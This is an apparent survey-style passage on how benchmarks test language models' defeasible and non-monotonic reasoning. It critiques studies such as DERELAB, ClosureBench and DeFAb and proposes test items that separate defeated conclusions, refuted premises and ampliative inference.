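A model can get these cases right by rarely changing its answer, so the researchers also measured what they call confirmation bias. For turns just after a model had answered "yes", they compared its accuracy when the new fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the new fact defeated it. On problems with default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time after a defeating fact, a gap of 94 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's gap was 67 points, but it shrank to 1 point when the model reasoned at length before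 answering, so the bias isn't a fixed limit on what such models can do.

"Confirmation bias" may be the wrong name for this, because a program that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. Distinguishing a preference for agreeable evidence from a reluctance to change any answer would also mean looking at turns where the model had just said "no" and the new fact restored the hypothesis. *DERELAB* doesn't report these separately. GPT-5.1 doesn't repeat "yes" everywhere, since its gap was only 25 points on problems about inheritance through a family tree.

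GPT-5-mini recognized 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 20 per cent of them. The model misjudged how much the facts mattered. The researchers also regard its answers as inconsistent, but as Pollock pointed out, a defeater can reduce support for a conclusion without defeating it, so someone can coherently accept a hypothesis while recognizing that a fact weakens it.

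*DERELAB* tests whether a model's answers match one particular non-monotonic consequence relation. The conclusions in the test are defeasible in the narrow sense because they come from rules with exceptions. A model that never withdraws the conclusion "the mip glows" behaves as if it had a fixed background assumption, so its reasoning is ampliative but monotonic.

*ArgGYM*, from September 2026, comes closer to testing defeasibility itself, because its twelve tasks concern reasons and what defeats them. One task is to list every claim whose status changes after an update. Another is to find where the support for a rejected claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 18 models tested, solved 82.4 per cent of all problems but only 57.5 per cent of the defeater-finding problems. An answer with a single wrong detail counted as a failure. With partial credit,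 the model scored 93.6 out of 100 on the same problems.

### Taking a premise away

A reasoner can also lose a conclusion because someone withdraws a premise. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with problems in which a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if no one does, the one with the highest score. For example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other problems someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

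Ten open-weight models were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent when it should stay the same. A test with only the first kind of problem would not have shown this weakness. When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, their accuracy on the second kind rose to 74.5 per cent. In some explanations, the models treated a candidate as disqualified when the user had only withdrawn its priority. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the scores don't show what the strongest current models can do.

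In classical logic, removing a premise can also remove a conclusion, so losing a conclusion this way doesn't show that a relation is non-monotonic. Park and colleagues tested whether models keep track of the support that remains, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did.

The answer B is also less secure after the withdrawal, even though it is the same answer. At first it followed from the rule and the fact that B had priority. Withdrawing that fact doesn't establish that nobody has priority, so to choose by score we have to presume that nobody does. The inference to B therefore becomes ampliative only after the withdrawal.

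### What counts as a premise for a language model

In their test, Park and colleagues tell the model to disregard an earlier sentence, but that sentence stays in the conversation. Whether this removes a premise depends on what counts as one. If every sentence in the prompt counts, the instruction adds a premise, and a changed answer shows that the model's inference is non-monotonic. If only the statements still in force count, the model has lost a premise, and its inference could still be monotonic even if its answer changes.

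Testers can find out which part of the task causes trouble by repeating it in a new conversation that never contained the withdrawn sentence. If a model chooses B there but not after the withdrawal, it can apply the rule but has trouble disregarding something it has already read.

It is harder to decide whether to count what a model learned in training as premises. Suppose the prompt says only that John was in Holland Park, and the model answers that he was in London. If we count only the prompt, the answer is ampliative, because the prompt doesn't entail it. If we also count "Holland Park is in London", which the model presumably learned in training, the answer is a deduction. But if the prompt says that Tweety is a bird, the answer "Tweety flies" is ampliative even if we also count "birds usually fly" as a premise.

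We can't count everything that might explain a model's answer as a premise. A trained model isn't a list of sentences, and an observer can always find assumptions that would entail whatever it says, as with a learning program's inductive bias. If a model was told that John was in Holland Park and answered that he was in Paris, we could credit it with the premise that Holland Park is in Paris. If we counted such assumptions as premises, no answer would be ampliative, even a made-up one.

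Counting only the prompt as premises is clearer, but recalling where a park is and guessing where John went next then count as the same kind of step. A compromise is to also count a stored claim if the model's answer includes it when someone asks about it in a separate conversation. This is similar to listing an assumption that a person would cite when challenged. The test is only a rough guide, because a model can store a fact without having used it in the inference.

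Many tests use invented words so that models have to take the facts from the prompt and can't rely on what they learned in training. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from August 2025, paired ordinary questions with versions about invented kinds such as "zarpies". The models' answers to the two versions were closely correlated (.95 on average), which suggests that they were responding mainly to the form of the argument.

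Even when a test uses invented words, a model keeps the habits of inference it has learned, such as how to read "normally" and whether to prefer a more specific rule. These habits work more like the doctor's rules for interpreting a blood test or a swab than like premises.

### Answers that go beyond the prompt

Medical diagnosis needs stored knowledge, so testers can't replace the diseases with invented ones. In the benchmark study in their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues used patient descriptions from the DDXPlus dataset for two diagnosis tasks. Models ranked diagnoses from a list in the selection task and had to name the diseases themselves in the generation task.

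| Model | Correct disease in top three when selecting | Correct disease in top three when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

Salimi and colleagues present this as their clearest evidence of a gap between selecting hypotheses and generating them. Part of the gap may exist because the list of options contains information. If 64 diseases are equally likely, naming the right one adds six bits to what you know, but choosing it from a list of eight known to include it adds only three. Selection is therefore a less ampliative task, even for a reasoner who is equally good at generating hypotheses and comparing them. The scoring also differed. In the generation task, a language model judged whether each answer matched the recorded disease, and a strict judge might reject a reasonable answer.

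Results on formal problems, where a model has to supply a missing fact that makes an observation derivable, depended even more on the dataset. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent on the AbductionRules dataset but 21.5 per cent on ProofWriter. Salimi and colleagues suggest that ProofWriter is harder partly because several missing facts may be plausible while the scoring requires an exact match.

The diagnosis task requires ampliative inference, but it doesn't show whether a model treats its diagnosis as defeasible. To find out, one would have to add a test result that rules out the model's first choice and ask again. Salimi and colleagues list reliance on static, single-shot benchmarks as one of the field's weaknesses.

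Nor does an accurate diagnosis show that the model knows it has gone beyond its evidence. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests something closer to this by asking three questions about the same inference:

- From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? (Yes.)
- Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? (No.)
- Does it deductively follow if the first premise is "all cats are cute"? (Yes.)

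On inferences of this form, 28 models averaged 80.5 per cent on the first question, 25.1 per cent on the second and 74.8 per cent on the third. They tended to say "yes" whether or not the premises guaranteed the conclusion. The newest models date from 2024, so these scores are historical, but the design is still useful. *DERELAB* couldn't reveal this mistake, because its "yes" covers both conclusions that the premises guarantee and conclusions that they only make presumable. Sandewall's simplified rule from 1971 also failed to distinguish the two.

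### One question with several right answers

A missing record can mean that something is false or only that nobody has recorded it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions about which meaning to assume. In one problem, software may go live if it has passed its tests and someone has approved it. The prompt says that the software has passed its tests but doesn't mention approval, and the model must answer whether it may go live.

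All three versions have the same facts and question, but different instructions. The answer is "unknown" under an open-world instruction and "false" under a closed-world one. Under the third kind of instruction, only certain types of record are complete, so the answer depends on whether permission to go live is one of them.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in three versions. In 128 of them the facts settle the answer, so the instruction makes no difference. A program that answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would therefore get 70 per cent of all questions right, but would not get all three versions right in any of the other 192 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly, but got all three versions right in only 77.4 per cent of those 192 scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick got all three right in 99.3 per cent of them, so the instructions were clear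 enough to follow.

When the prompt includes the premise that the relevant records are complete, "it may not go live" follows from the premises, so the conclusion isn't ampliative. If the user then says that the records were incomplete, the answer should return to "unknown". This change removes a premise, so this part of the test doesn't require a non-monotonic consequence relation. Belardinelli and colleagues found that models usually accepted a new statement of completeness, but several went back to "unknown" too readily when the user narrowed that statement, even if the narrower version still covered the question.

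Bao and colleagues tested a similar choice about the word "not". Suppose the hall is open if the library isn't, and the library is open if the hall isn't. There are two consistent ways to complete this information, with only the hall open or with only the library open. Asked whether the hall is open, a credulous reasoner says "yes", but a skeptical one doesn't accept that it is. Under the well-founded semantics, another standard reading, the answer is "undefined".

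When the prompt named the reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main set correctly. The open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 31 and 74 per cent, depending on the model and the reading. This contrast is a good reason not to treat the failures of small models as limits of language models in general. It also shows why testers need to specify a consequence relation, since non-monotonicity alone doesn't determine whether a model should reason credulously or skeptically.

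### Three test items that separate the distinctions

Testers can separate the three distinctions by asking more than whether an answer changes. Suppose they ask a model these questions about each conclusion:

1. Do you accept it? (They ask this before and after an update.)
2. Before the update, could everything in the prompt have been true and the conclusion false?
3. After the update, do you think that any of the earlier statements was false?

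Question 1 tests whether the model withdraws a conclusion when given a new premise. Question 2 tests whether it recognizes an ampliative inference. Question 3 tests whether it can distinguish a defeated conclusion from a refuted premise. The three items below have different right answers.

Suppose a user gives a model a closed-world list: "The records in this conversation cover every member of a club and nobody else. There are records for Ada, Ben and Chloe." These statements guarantee that Dev isn't a member. If the user then adds, "There is also a record for Dev, who has been a member for years," Dev is a member, and the claim that the records covered everyone was false when the user made it. If the user had instead added that Dev has applied to join, the model should still conclude that he isn't a member.

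Suppose a prompt contains two reports, "The parcel is red and weighs two kilos" and "The van left at nine," and the instruction, "If reports conflict, accept only what follows whichever of the conflicting reports you discard." The model should accept that the parcel weighs two kilos, because the first report says so. Then a new report says that the parcel isn't red. If we discard the new report, the parcel weighs two kilos, but if we discard the first, we have no information about its weight. The model should therefore suspend judgment about the weight, but still accept that the van left at nine.

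In one example of a default with an exception, the prompt is "Trains on this line normally stop at Elm Road. The 8:15 and the 8:30 are trains on this line." Both trains presumably stop there, but the prompt doesn't guarantee it. The user then adds, "The 8:15 is an express, and expresses on this line normally don't stop at Elm Road." Now the 8:15 presumably doesn't stop there, although everything in the original prompt is still true. The 8:30 presumably still does.

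| | Closed-world list | Inconsistent reports | Default with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Dev isn't a member | The parcel weighs two kilos | The 8:15 stops at Elm Road |
| Accept it before the update? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept it after the update? | No, Dev is a member | No, suspend judgment | No, it presumably doesn't stop |
| Could the prompt have been true and the conclusion false? | No | No | Yes |
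| Was an earlier statement false? | Yes | Possibly, since either the first report or the new one is false | No |

A test that records only whether the model accepts the conclusion would give the same result for all three items. A model might answer the other questions correctly because it has learned to give the right description of its reasoning, without reasoning that way. Testers should therefore use many versions of the items with different wording, including some with invented words.

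A test with conflicting premises needs to tell models how to handle the conflict. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models a fact, a chain of rules leading to X₅ (such as "if X₀ then X₁" and "if X₁ then X₂"), and a statement that X₂ is false, then asked whether X₅ is true. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, but didn't tell the models to give this answer when premises conflict.

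On Rescher and Manor's account, "Indeterminate" is right if we accept only inevitable consequences, because X₅ doesn't follow if we keep the denial of X₂ and discard the starting fact. But X₅ is a weak consequence, because it follows if we discard the denial instead. A model that answers "True" could be using this more permissive standard, or it could have overlooked the contradiction. The models trained only to follow instructions scored close to zero, while those trained to reason step by step did somewhat better. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is a convention and doesn't come from classical logic. All sixteen models were open-weight, and the comparison is little evidence of how larger ones would perform.

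The item about trains has a harder version, in which the model has to supply the exception itself. Suppose it is told only that the 8:15, an express, didn't stop at Elm Road. It could add "except the 8:15" to the rule, but would wrongly predict that the next express will stop. If it added "except all trains", it could no longer correctly conclude that the 8:30 stops. A good test therefore has to include both another express and an ordinary train.

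Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, found this problem in their own test, built from a gene database. Models had to fill gaps in a theory or add exceptions to its rules, and a program checked the consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks, but so did simple symbolic methods. Only 36 of the tasks required an exception, and naming a single individual was enough to pass, because the program could reject exceptions that were too broad but not ones that were too narrow. Cooper and colleagues are now developing a version in which an exception must also cover other relevant cases.
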